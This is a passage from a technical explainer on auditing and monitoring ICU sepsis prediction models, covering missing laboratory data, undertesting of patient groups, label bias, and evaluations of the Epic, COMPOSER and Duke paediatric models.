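Including the pattern of missing tests is most justified when nobody will use the prediction to decide whom to test, such as when planning beds or comparing death rates between ICUs after adjusting for how ill their patients were. In the 2012 Challenge data, adding indicators for missing values raised Singh and colleagues' AUROC for predicting short stays from 0.737 to 0.814, a much larger gain than for deaths or sepsis. However, ICUs that order more tests could appear to have sicker patients, which would distort comparisons between them.

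A sensible way to build a sepsis warning model is to start without indicators and add them only if they help on the hourly task. A gain in AUROC is not enough to show that they do. The builder should also compare the models at the same alert rate, looking at sensitivity in each patient group alongside that group's testing rates. If the indicators mostly add alerts for a group that clinicians already test more, the builder should leave them out. The comparison should also cover the cases that matter most, septic patients whom the model flags before clinicians suspect sepsis.

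A builder can check whether a model responds to test orders by taking held-out patients who have no lactate result, giving each a normal value, setting any "lactate measured" indicator to 1, and recalculating the risk. A normal result should leave the risk about the same or lower it. If many patients cross the alert threshold, the model is reacting to the test order itself. The same check works for tree-based models that handle missing values themselves, and for other tests that clinicians order on suspicion, such as arterial blood gases.

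The builder should also ask the hospital's clinicians which tests follow a protocol and whether any protocol is about to change. If every patient gets a test at 5 a.m., an indicator for that test carries little information about whether clinicians suspect sepsis, but the weight the model gives it may become misleading if the unit stops the routine draw.

Some developers withhold the prediction when a key test is missing. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also from 2026, reports that the developer recommends discarding scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because those scores varied widely in internal tests. This avoids falsely reassuring clinicians but leaves untested patients without a score. The evaluation also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. A hospital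 that withholds scores should count how often it does so in each patient group, and how many of those patients turn out to have sepsis.

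## Checking performance in each patient group

A model's builder or an outside auditor can test the trained model on held-out patients and compare its performance in each group. The comparison is difficult because some groups contain very few septic patients, and because the labels used to score the model have the same gaps as its training data. Whoever runs the comparison should decide which groups to compare and how many alerts to allow before seeing any results, since some comparison will usually make a model look fair.

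### Choosing the groups

The audit should cover age, sex, race and any other group that clinicians test more or less often than others, such as patients with limited English or patients at a particular hospital. It should also cover combinations of these groups. Suppose a test set has 50 septic patients in each of four groups, and a model flags 25 of the Black women, 35 of the Black men, 35 of the White women and 25 of the White men. Its sensitivity is 60% for Black patients, White patients, women and men, but 50% for Black women and White men.

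Groups that combine traits, such as race and insurance, quickly become too small to measure performance reliably. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on simulated patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases including sepsis. They measured the gap between two groups as the difference in sensitivity or in false alarm rate, whichever was larger. Combining race with insurance produced the largest average gap, 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the smallest of the 14 combined groups had about three patients with the disease, and with groups this small, the largest gap between any two will often be big by chance. The researchers do not treat these gaps as findings, and say that testing them would have required setting a minimum group size in advance.

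An auditor can also use an algorithm to find groups for which a model performs poorly. In *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using conformal trees* (2023), Smith, Holder and colleagues ran a sepsis model on ICU patients who had sepsis and calculated its accuracy for each patient. They then fitted a decision tree that split the patients by features such as age, race, insurance and other diseases, to find branches with low accuracy. They reported bias only if the accuracy interval for one branch lay entirely below the intervals for the others, at 80% confidence.

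At Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta (10,274 encounters, 1,770 with sepsis), the model did worse for patients on ventilators who were younger than 45 and lived more than 3.35 miles from the hospital, a group few auditors would have thought to check. At Emory University Hospital (69,232 encounters, 5,704 with sepsis), the same method found no biased group. The worst group would have counted as biased only if the confidence level had been lowered to 40%.

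The Grady result needs confirmation in other patients. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because a model that never raises an alert for a patient who becomes septic on day 4 is still right for most of that patient's hours. The study kept fewer than one in ten of Grady's ICU encounters, partly because it required 24 hours of continuous data, so it provides little evidence about patients with sparse records. In *Battling Bias in Sepsis Prediction*, a talk on the method, Holder noted that the tree can change when the auditor picks a different performance measure. He listed bias in missing data, with a question mark, among the possible causes of unfair predictions.

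### Fixing the alert rate

Roy and colleagues recommend comparing sepsis models by the share of cases they miss at a fixed alert rate. A missed case can be fatal, but staff who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore them. The auditor should therefore choose an overall alert rate that staff can handle, such as 10%, and apply the threshold that produces it to all patients. The auditor should also report the alert rate for each group.

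Comparing models or sites at a fixed sensitivity can hide a large difference in workload. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used sepsis models in US hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluates its second version on 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at four health systems that had adopted it. The researchers chose a threshold at each site that caught 60% of septic patients. Based on the reported sepsis and false alarm rates, these thresholds flagged about 19% of encounters at the University of Michigan but only 5% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 35 in Cleveland, so a hospital cannot simply copy another hospital's threshold.

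The auditor also has to decide whether to count patients or individual predictions. At Michigan, 13% of the patients the model flagged went on to develop sepsis. When the researchers counted every score above the threshold, only about 2% of those scores came in the four hours before sepsis. Long stays inflate patients' highest scores, so an auditor who counts patients should compare groups over the same window, such as the first 24 hours.

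### Reporting sensitivity, precision and calibration

Precision is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. A group can have the same sensitivity as another but lower precision, which means more unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics. Every estimate needs a confidence interval, because the number of septic patients in a group may be small even when the group is large. If a model flags 42 of a group's 70 septic patients, its sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 71%.

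Roy and colleagues give a formula for the smallest gap that an audit can reliably detect. With n septic patients in each group and a sensitivity of about p,

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

This gives the auditor an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. For a sensitivity of about 60%, the formula gives these values:

| Septic patients in each group | Smallest detectable gap in sensitivity |
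|---|---|
| 50 | 27 points |
| 100 | 19 points |
| 350 | 10 points |
| 1,500 | 5 points |

A result of "no significant difference" is therefore uninformative without the number of septic patients. In the simulations, the gap between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, but the simulations could not detect a gap smaller than 0.33. Even with 880 septic patients, split between two hospitals, Siddappa and colleagues' test set was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 9 points.

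The auditor should check calibration in each group both overall and near the alert threshold, because a model can have a low average error and still be poorly calibrated in part of the risk range. In the simulations, the error in the worst part of the range was about five times the average error.

Better calibration does not guarantee a smaller gap in missed cases between patient groups. Roy and colleagues recalibrated the simulated scores separately for each insurance group, which improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. Giving each group its own alert threshold narrowed the gap in all 48 runs. A hospital that did this would need to know each patient's group at the bedside and have legal and ethical approval to treat groups differently.

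### Splitting patients by laboratory data

The next step is to divide patients by how many laboratory results they had before the prediction and repeat the comparison within each of these groups. Results that arrive later should not count, because clinicians order many tests after they recognise sepsis.

Suppose a model catches 70% of septic patients with many laboratory results and 40% of those with few. If 80% of group A's septic patients and 50% of group B's have many results, the overall sensitivity is 64% in group A and 55% in group B. The model is equally sensitive in both groups for patients with similar amounts of data, so the 9-point difference comes entirely from how much data each group has. The builder should therefore improve predictions for patients with few results, or the hospital should test group B sooner.

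The auditor should also report the overall gap, since patients in group B are worse off whatever the cause. The figures are least reliable for patients with few laboratory results, because these patients probably include the most unlabelled sepsis cases.

### Repeating the audit with other imputations and labels

A performance gap between patient groups may depend on the imputation method or the rule used to label sepsis. Models that differ only in imputation method can have nearly equal AUROC and still flag quite different patients, so the auditor should retrain the model with two or three methods and repeat the group comparison each time. The auditor can test other label rules without retraining by scoring the same predictions against each set of labels.

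*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports how the second version of the Epic model performed on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. Clinicians did not see the scores. The researchers labelled sepsis by three rules: Sepsis-3, a rule based on SEP-1, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for tracking sepsis rates.

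| Label rule | Septic Black patients | Septic White patients | AUROC, Black patients (95% interval) | AUROC, White patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 495 | 4,520 | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.93) | 0.88 (0.88 to 0.89) |
| SEP-1 | 192 | 1,842 | 0.96 (0.95 to 0.96) | 0.93 (0.93 to 0.94) |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 336 | 2,992 | 0.89 (0.87 to 0.90) | 0.84 (0.83 to 0.84) |

The model's AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients under every rule for defining sepsis, although the number of septic patients more than halved between the first rule and the second. AUROC was also a little higher for women than for men under Sepsis-3 (0.90 and 0.88) and higher for Hispanic patients than for others (0.92 and 0.89).

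These gaps may reflect the mix of patients more than the model itself. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the model's AUROC was 0.92 for people sent home from the emergency department and 0.75 for those admitted from it, because patients are easier to rank by risk in a group that includes many people with minor problems. If a larger share of Black patients' visits were for minor problems, their AUROC would be higher even if the model caught no more of their sepsis. The comparison by race also doesn't include sensitivity at an alert threshold, which would show whether the model caught more of their labelled sepsis cases.

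All three rules depend on cultures, antibiotics or laboratory results that a clinician ordered, so they could agree and still all miss the same untested patients.

### How missing labels hide a gap

In the cohort with 100 septic patients in each group, clinicians test 90 in group A and 70 in group B, and only the tested patients have a sepsis label. Suppose a model flags 60% of the tested septic patients and none of the untested ones, perhaps because it relies on laboratory values.

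| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients with a label | 90 | 70 |
| Labelled patients whom the model flags | 54 | 42 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| True sensitivity | 54% | 42% |

The audit shows no gap between the groups, but the model misses 58 septic patients in group B and 46 in group A. A confidence interval doesn't help, because it accounts only for chance error. Group B's interval, 48% to 71%, excludes the true value.

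In general, if clinicians test a share t of a group's septic patients,

true sensitivity = t × (sensitivity in tested patients) + (1 − t) × (sensitivity in untested patients)

An audit measures sensitivity only among tested patients. If the model caught 30% of the untested septic patients instead of none, true sensitivity would be 57% in group A and 51% in group B, and the gap the audit misses would be half as large. That gap would disappear only if the model caught untested septic patients as often as tested ones.

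Calibration can also mislead in a more harmful way. Suppose another model correctly predicts an average risk of 10% in both groups. Against the labelled rates of 9% and 7%, it appears to overestimate risk by 11% in group A and 43% in group B. A builder who recalibrated the model to each group's labels would lower predicted risk most in group B, the group that clinicians test least.

### Estimating the missed cases

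#### Chart review

Reviewing charts is the most direct remedy, and it works best if reviewers sample flagged and unflagged patients separately. Suppose the model flagged 30 of group B's 600 untested patients. Reviewers read all 30 charts and a random third of the other 570. They find 9 septic patients among the flagged and 7 among the unflagged, which implies about 21 unflagged cases. Adding these patients to the 70 already known to be septic, of whom the model flagged 42, gives 51 flagged out of about 100. The model's sensitivity is then about 51% instead of the measured 60%.

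The estimate is rough, because seven cases in 190 charts are compatible with 10 to 42 cases among the 570, which would put sensitivity between 42% and 57%. Even the upper end is below 60%, though, so 220 charts would be enough to show that the labels overstate the model's sensitivity in this group.

#### Outcomes that need no test

An auditor can check the model against deaths, or against the start of ventilation or of drugs to support blood pressure. For example, the auditor can calculate the share of patients who died in each group that the model had flagged. If the model flagged 70% of those in group A and 50% in group B, the records of the unflagged patients who died in group B are worth reading first.

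Death is a crude substitute for sepsis, however. In the four-system Epic study, 54% of the 1,631 encounters that ended in a death in hospital had no sepsis label. Some of these deaths were presumably from missed sepsis, but many must have had other causes, which a sepsis model isn't designed to predict. Groups may also differ in how often families decide to stop treatment.

#### Bounds on the missed cases

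An auditor without chart reviews can still calculate the best and worst cases. The table shows both for group B, where the model flagged 42 of 70 labelled patients.

| Unlabelled septic patients in group B | Sensitivity if the model flagged none of them | Sensitivity if it flagged all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 53% | 65% |
| 30 | 42% | 72% |

The number of untested patients the model flagged limits how high its sensitivity could be. If it flagged only 10 of them, it caught at most 10 of the 30 unlabelled cases, and its sensitivity is at most 52%. For group A, with 10 unlabelled cases, the range is 54% to 64%. When the ranges for two groups overlap this much, we cannot tell from the labels which group the model performs better for.

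#### Automated diagnosis

Some audit tools try to automatically identify the cause of a performance gap between patient groups. Roy and colleagues tested one that classified each gap as a fault of the model or of the labels. It was right in all 144 simulated cases where it had the correct inputs and at most one cause was present. When both causes were present, it attributed the gap to the model in 21 of 48 runs and to the labels in the other 27. With the wrong input columns, it reported no meaningful gap in 36 of 48 runs, although the model was at fault in every one, and nothing in its output revealed the mistake.

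### Scoring predictions before clinicians act

An alert is of little use if the clinician has already ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, but most evaluations still count it as a success because they include every prediction made before the patient met the sepsis definition. Clinicians often act before then. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. An alert six hours before onset, as in the PhysioNet Challenge, would have come about an hour after the clinicians' average recommended start time.

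#### The first version of the Epic model

The original Epic Sepsis Model shows how much the choice of label and timing can matter. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 external validation on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine found 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In that validation, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A billing code usually records a diagnosis clinicians have already made, so this definition probably favours a model that follows their decisions.

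In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then tested the same model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the septic cases, clinicians had ordered cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the sepsis definition. The researchers scored the model three times, discarding more of the later predictions each time.

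| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of these orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When the first blood culture order was the only cutoff for the evaluation, the AUROC was 0.53. The model's inputs included antibiotics, and it appears to have got most of its accuracy from signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

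The drop is also partly due to the model having less data before treatment. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis definition. To test this, Kamran and colleagues split septic patients into five equal groups by number of orders. The model did worse before treatment in every group, though the difference shrank as the number of orders rose. They also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's.

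The scoring method may also help explain why the AUROC was below 0.5. The researchers used each patient's highest score. Half of the septic patients met the definition within 5 hours of admission, while half of the others stayed for more than 86 hours, so patients without sepsis may have had many more chances to reach a high score.

#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals train on their own data. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUROCs for the original version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. An Epic spokesperson told the trade journalist Vaidya that a critical meta-analysis had mostly covered the first-generation models.

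The second version performs better. In the four-system study, its AUROC before patients met Sepsis-3 ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order lowered the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03. Among the septic patients the model flagged, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The hospitals were already using the alerts, so an alert may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that later produced a sepsis label. The evaluation also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which removed 9.8% to 30.1% of septic encounters, depending on the site. A group whose blood counts arrive later would lose more of its septic patients this way.

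The Mass General Brigham study avoided the first problem because clinicians never saw the scores. Counting only predictions made before the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the model's AUROC for Sepsis-3, but counting only those made before the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. That drop is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that performance before clinical recognition did not fall significantly. Average precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same comparison, so the restriction probably also changed the mix of patients.

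The AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours may be more relevant to an ICU. It was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in the ICU. The four-system study has no separate ICU results.

#### Timing and patient groups

Scoring only the predictions made before clinicians act also matters for comparing groups. Suppose clinicians suspect sepsis four hours before onset in group A but one hour before in group B, and a model mostly reacts to their orders. The usual evaluation would show a four-hour warning for group A and a one-hour warning for group B. If the auditor discards predictions made after the first order, both warnings disappear, and the evaluation measures how well the model finds patients whom nobody suspects yet. None of these Epic studies appears to report that result by race or sex.

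### Audits that found no gap

The four-system study's fairness audit compared AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each site. Performance was closely related to how common sepsis was in each group, and the researchers found no major deviations from that pattern. This is the largest audit of a sepsis model in everyday use, but some groups had few septic patients. Michigan had 32 septic Asian patients and 1,078 septic White patients, enough to reliably detect a difference in sensitivity between the two groups only if it was about 25 percentage points or more.

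The audit also relied on Sepsis-3 labels, so it could not count patients who had sepsis but no label. The share of encounters with a sepsis label was higher for White patients than for Black patients at all four sites.

| Site | White patients with a sepsis label | Black patients with a sepsis label |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.8% | 3.0% |
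| Emory | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| MetroHealth | 2.3% | 1.3% |

Undertesting could produce this pattern, but so could differences in age or in the reasons for coming to hospital, which these counts don't adjust for. The pattern was reversed in Kamran and colleagues' earlier data from the same Michigan hospital, in which 6.2% of Black patients and 4.7% of White patients had a sepsis label. That study covered only admitted patients and used a different definition of sepsis. Since the group with the higher sepsis rate can change when the patients and the definition change, an AUROC comparison based on one set of labels is weak evidence that a model is fair.

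Prasad and colleagues also found no gap when they audited their restricted-input model, but their audit was much smaller. With the two Atlanta results included, the findings are mixed, and the only gap anyone found affected a group that a standard comparison by race or sex would have missed.

### What reporting standards ask for

Readers can judge a check of performance by patient group only if the authors report how they ran it. Lee and colleagues' September 2026 review of 34 sepsis models describes the reporting of missing-data mechanisms and imputation as inconsistent, but gives no overall count. Its bias table rates missing data a low concern in 33 of the 34 studies. Both could be true if a study could earn a low rating by naming its method, even if the method didn't suit untested patients. Calibration was a more obvious weakness, with 23 of the 34 studies marked "not reported" for calibration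 or alert thresholds. The ratings have no category for performance by patient group.

Two standards now cover these points. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item reporting checklist for prediction model studies. Its items include how researchers handled missing data and how well the model performed, with confidence intervals, including in key patient groups. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is a tool for assessing such studies. Its questions cover the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, including whether researchers handled missing data appropriately.

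A paper can follow the checklist and still not provide an informative audit. Both evaluations of the second Epic version followed TRIPOD+AI, and both reported AUROC by race, but neither paper's main results include sensitivity by race at the alert threshold. An author can also satisfy the item on missing data by writing "we used forward fill", without checking whether the performance gap changes with another method.

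TRIPOD+AI also includes an item on whether the outcome was assessed consistently across sociodemographic groups. An author who applied the same Sepsis-3 program to every record could reasonably answer yes, but should also report any difference in how often each group was tested. If clinicians measured bilirubin in 90% of one group and 60% of another, the program was less likely to detect liver failure in the second group.

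## Monitoring the model once it is in use

A hospital tests a sepsis model before launch on records the model did not influence. Once the model is in use, its alerts and scores affect which tests clinicians order, and therefore which results and sepsis labels enter the record. If the hospital later retrains the model on those records, an error in the first version can carry over into the second. Staff who monitor the model therefore need to track which tests clinicians order as well as the model's accuracy.

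### How a model changes its own data

Chang and colleagues hypothesize a feedback loop in which clinicians undertest a group, so the labels miss some of its cases. A model trained on those labels would then underestimate the group's risk, and clinicians who trusted its low scores would continue to undertest the group. No published study appears to have followed this loop in a sepsis model that a hospital was using.

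Whether the loop develops depends on how clinicians respond to the model. Alerts can prompt tests that nobody would have ordered, and low scores can lead clinicians to skip tests. The table uses the two groups of 1,000 patients from the labelling example, each with 100 septic patients. The model catches a smaller share of group B's cases because it learned from labels that missed more of them. The calculation assumes that clinicians test every patient the model flags and that, because of low scores, they skip a third of the other tests they would have ordered.

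| Septic patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested without the model | 90 | 70 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 72 | 40 |
| Test skipped because of a low score | 6 | 10 |
| Test added because of an alert | 2 | 3 |
| Tested with the model in use | 86 | 63 |

In the next training set, 6.3% of group B is labeled septic instead of 7%, although the true rate is still 10%. A model calibrated to the new labels underestimates group B's risk by 37%, up from 30%, and group A's by 14%, up from 10%. The model then flags fewer patients from group B and gives clinicians more low scores to act on.

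In this example, the harm comes entirely from how clinicians respond to low scores. If they ignored low scores and responded only to alerts, they would test 92 septic patients in group A and 73 in group B, which is more in both groups than they would test without the model.

A successful alert can also distort the data used to retrain the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of models that influence the outcomes they predict, gives the example of a patient flagged as likely to return to hospital. Staff arrange follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the prediction looks wrong in the record. Similarly, early antibiotics may stop a patient's SOFA score from rising by 2 points, and the retrained model learns that the warning signs in that patient's chart were harmless. The review notes that such effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

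Some experiments outside medicine suggest that retraining can increase bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied models whose new training data came partly from people and partly from the model's own predictions. Retraining made image classifiers more accurate but also more biased, so a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could miss a similar increase in bias. A sepsis model affects its future training data less directly, through clinicians' orders, so the effect may be weaker.

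### Breaking the loop

The simplest precaution is to show staff the model's alerts but not its low scores. Clinicians can still take the absence of an alert as reassurance, so they also need to know that the model misses many septic patients who have had few tests.

The hospital should also store every score and alert with its time, so that modellers can tell which tests followed an alert and compare patients with similar charts from before and after launch. Without this log, modellers cannot separate the model's influence from a change in the patients.

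Retraining needs some labels that do not depend on the model. With ethical approval, a hospital could run the SOFA blood tests on a random 20% of unflagged patients and have a clinician review the results. If group B has 800 unflagged patients a year and 5% of them are septic, the sample would include 160 patients and about eight cases. Each sampled patient would count five times in retraining, to represent the unflagged patients who were not sampled. The hospital would know each patient's chance of being tested, which avoids the main weakness of reweighting ordinary records, where that chance has to be estimated. Eight cases a year are too few to train a model on, but several years of samples would show whether the labels in ordinary records were getting worse.

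### Duke's childhood sepsis model

Duke Health in North Carolina found a gap in testing while it was developing a model. In 2019, data scientist Mark Sendak and paediatric emergency physician Emily Sterrett began work on an algorithm to detect sepsis in children in Duke's emergency department. The team spent a month defining sepsis from vital signs and laboratory tests because billing data were often incomplete, according to Tradeoffs (2023), a US health policy news organisation. For the first 18 months, they checked after every change that the algorithm detected sepsis equally well in children of every race and ethnicity.

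Those checks missed a delay that could already be in the data. In late 2022, Ganga Moorthy, a researcher in paediatric infectious diseases at Duke, showed the team that doctors took longer to order blood tests for Hispanic children eventually diagnosed with sepsis than for White children. Tradeoffs reported that the delay may have been one to two hours. Moorthy suspected that families were waiting for interpreters, or that doctors took illness in White children more seriously. Because late tests produce late sepsis labels, the algorithm could learn that sepsis progresses more slowly in Hispanic children.

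After about two more months of analysis, the team concluded that the algorithm did not predict sepsis later for Hispanic children and so did not need correcting. Sendak's best guess was that Duke had treated too few children with sepsis for the algorithm to learn the delay. But a shortage of cases would also make a delay in the predictions hard to detect, and the published accounts give no figures for the comparison.

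In a Duke poster, *Evaluation of a Digital Phenotype for the Early Recognition of Pediatric Sepsis*, Prizant, Saleh and colleagues examined 28,399 hospital stays between November 2016 and April 2023. Only 978 met an established research definition of childhood sepsis. Hispanic children accounted for 13% of all stays. If their share of the sepsis stays was the same, there were about 130 sepsis stays among Hispanic children in six and a half years.

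The tool on the poster uses a rule to detect sepsis as it happens, rather than predicting it. It flagged 3,104 stays. Black children accounted for 36% of these, compared with 31% of all stays. The poster does not adjust for illness, so the difference could reflect more sepsis, more testing or both. Tradeoffs reported that the algorithm was due to go live in summer 2023, but the poster lists bedside use as a next step, after a silent validation. During that validation, the tool would run without staff seeing its output.

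The team mainly changed its approach. Sendak planned to bring in anthropologists, sociologists, patients and community members, who might notice problems such as a wait for an interpreter. Duke researchers also published a general method to help healthcare organisations stop AI tools from worsening health inequities, in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2024).

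Hospitals can also shorten the delay itself. In *Causal Association of Physician-in-Triage with Improved Pediatric Sepsis Care*, Moorthy, Pung and colleagues (2023) studied a programme in which a senior physician assessed children before they had a room in the emergency department. The programme cut the average time to a first examination by 14 minutes, and staff recognised sepsis and gave antibiotics sooner. Earlier care helps patients and would also make the onset times in future training data more accurate.

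### Withholding a score when data are sparse

COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, labels an hour "indeterminate" instead of giving a score when a patient's data look too unfamiliar. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* explains that a patient with many missing values and no obvious signs of sepsis may otherwise get a low score that falsely reassures staff.

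The developers chose two reference sets of patient-hours from the training data, one from septic patients and one from patients without sepsis. They picked the sets partly by how many values were missing. The model then checks each new hour in three steps:

1. It measures how much the new hour differs from the hours in each reference set.
2. For each set, it calculates the share of reference hours that are at least as unusual as the new one.
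3. If that share is 5% or less for both sets, the model withholds the score. Otherwise it calculates the risk of sepsis.

COMPOSER also gives a laboratory result, such as a lactate, less weight as it ages. This step is meant to stop the model from using the frequency of testing as a sign of illness, which would make it dependent on one hospital's testing habits.

In an external test on ICU patients at Emory, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six.

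In the three ICU datasets, COMPOSER withheld a score for 25 to 28% of hours without sepsis and 12 to 14% of septic hours. Across the datasets, a median of 1.1% of septic patients received no score in any septic hour. These figures are reassuring, but they rely on Sepsis-3 labels, which miss septic patients with too few tests, and the model withholds scores when data are sparse. The true share of septic patients without a score is therefore probably higher, especially in an undertested group.

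The paper reports these rates by hospital and unit, but not by race, sex or language. It acknowledges that there is no obvious way for staff to treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. It suggests separating out the indeterminate results caused by missing data, for which the software could recommend more laboratory tests.

A newer version, COMPOSER-LLM, adds a large language model, an AI system that can read free text. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how it consults the clinical notes when the risk score is in an uncertain range (0.5 to 0.75). Notes may help with undertested patients, as they do in chart review, but they can be less detailed for patients who speak little English. The study began predictions two hours after triage and left out patients without a heart rate or blood pressure reading by then, so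 it provides no evidence about the patients with the least data.

### What happened when staff used COMPOSER

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared septic patients in two San Diego emergency departments before and after the COMPOSER model went live in December 2022. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month and chose whether to notify a doctor. In the five months after launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% expected from earlier trends (95% interval 9.8 to 13.0%).

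The study was not randomised, and the model's alerts may have changed who counted as septic by leading staff to order cultures and antibiotics for milder cases. That would lower the death rate without saving anyone. The departments recorded 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before launch and 7.9 a day after it. Winter infections could also explain the rise, since the later period ran from December to April. The patients' typical SOFA scores and lactate levels did not change, which makes it less likely that the alerts added milder cases.

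The model's effect on testing was small. Staff measured lactate around the onset of severe sepsis in 85.6% of cases, within the range expected without the model (81.3 to 85.8%). Repeat testing after a high first result was slightly more common than expected (98.6% versus 97.3%). But the study included only patients with a sepsis label, so it cannot show whether alerts or low scores changed testing among patients whose sepsis went unrecorded.

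The main results do not include deaths by race or ethnicity, and the study was too small for that comparison. After launch, 120 Black patients had sepsis. If the model had helped them as much as the average patient, about 11 would have died instead of 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at the safety-net hospital, which treats patients whatever their ability to pay, but not at the other hospital. This is a hopeful sign for patients with poor access to care, though a significant result at only one hospital does not prove that the effects differed.

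Evidence from ICUs is more limited. The San Diego researchers cite a randomised trial of a different model that found fewer deaths and shorter stays, but with 142 patients it was too small to show which patients benefited. A hospital group could get stronger evidence by switching on alerts at its sites in stages, in random order, so that seasonal changes affect sites with and without the model alike. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) used this design in four paediatric emergency departments.

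### Recommending the next test

Another way to handle missing data is to tell clinicians which test to order. SepsisLab, a research system, ranks the missing laboratory tests by how much each would help the prediction, according to Medical Xpress (2024). It also estimates how the patient's risk would change with different results.

For each missing test, the software generates several plausible values and calculates how much the predicted risk varies across them. If a patient's estimated risk would be 10% with a normal lactate and 45% with a high one, but about 20% whatever the sodium, the lactate test is more useful. Clinicians can see how a test might change the estimated risk before drawing blood.

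*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) reports a simulation in which the researchers hid all laboratory results, as if each patient had just arrived, and let the algorithm choose which to reveal. With only 9.6% of the results, it performed almost as well as with all of them. This suggests a hospital could get useful predictions from a few well-chosen tests, which matters most where laboratory capacity is limited.

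A simulation on old records can reveal only results that exist, so it provides little evidence about patients whom clinicians never tested. As in imputation, the plausible values also come from tested patients, so the software may underestimate how much a test would reveal in a group that clinicians test less. The evaluation did not measure whether clinicians followed the recommendations or whether patients did better.

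Test recommendations that depend on a patient's estimated risk can also reproduce undertesting. *DECIDE-Lab*, a 2026 framework for choosing tests, calculates when a result could change the decision to treat. In its example, a lactate result could do so only if the patient's probability of sepsis is between about 23% and 45%. Below that range, even a high lactate would not justify treatment, and above it, even a normal one would not justify waiting.

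Suppose two patients, one from each group in the earlier example, both have a true probability of 28%. If the model underestimates group A's risk by 10%, it predicts 25% for the first patient, and the lactate test is worthwhile. If it underestimates group B's risk by 30%, it predicts 20% for the second patient, and the framework would advise against testing. A hospital should therefore define a minimum set of tests for every ICU patient and use the framework's recommendations only to add to it.

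### Tracking tests and alerts by group

The San Diego team monitors COMPOSER with a dashboard that tracks the median of every input and shows when one moves outside limits taken from the training data. Every two weeks, the team also calculates sensitivity and precision. If performance falls below a preset level, the team has a written plan to retrain the model, which had not been necessary when they published.

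This is a good basis for detecting broken data feeds, but it could miss a change in how often clinicians order tests. If the share of patients with a lactate result fell from 80% to 50%, the median lactate might barely move. Sensitivity could even rise, because sepsis cases that clinicians no longer tested would not be labeled as sepsis. A hospital also needs to track the measures in the table, calculated separately for each patient group.

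| Measure | Compare with | Example of a trigger for review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with a lactate result within six hours | The year before launch | A fall of 9 points over three months |
| Time to the first lactate test, counting untested patients as still waiting | The year before launch | A delay of one hour in any group |
| Share of hours without a score | Other groups in the same unit | A rate 1.5 times as high |
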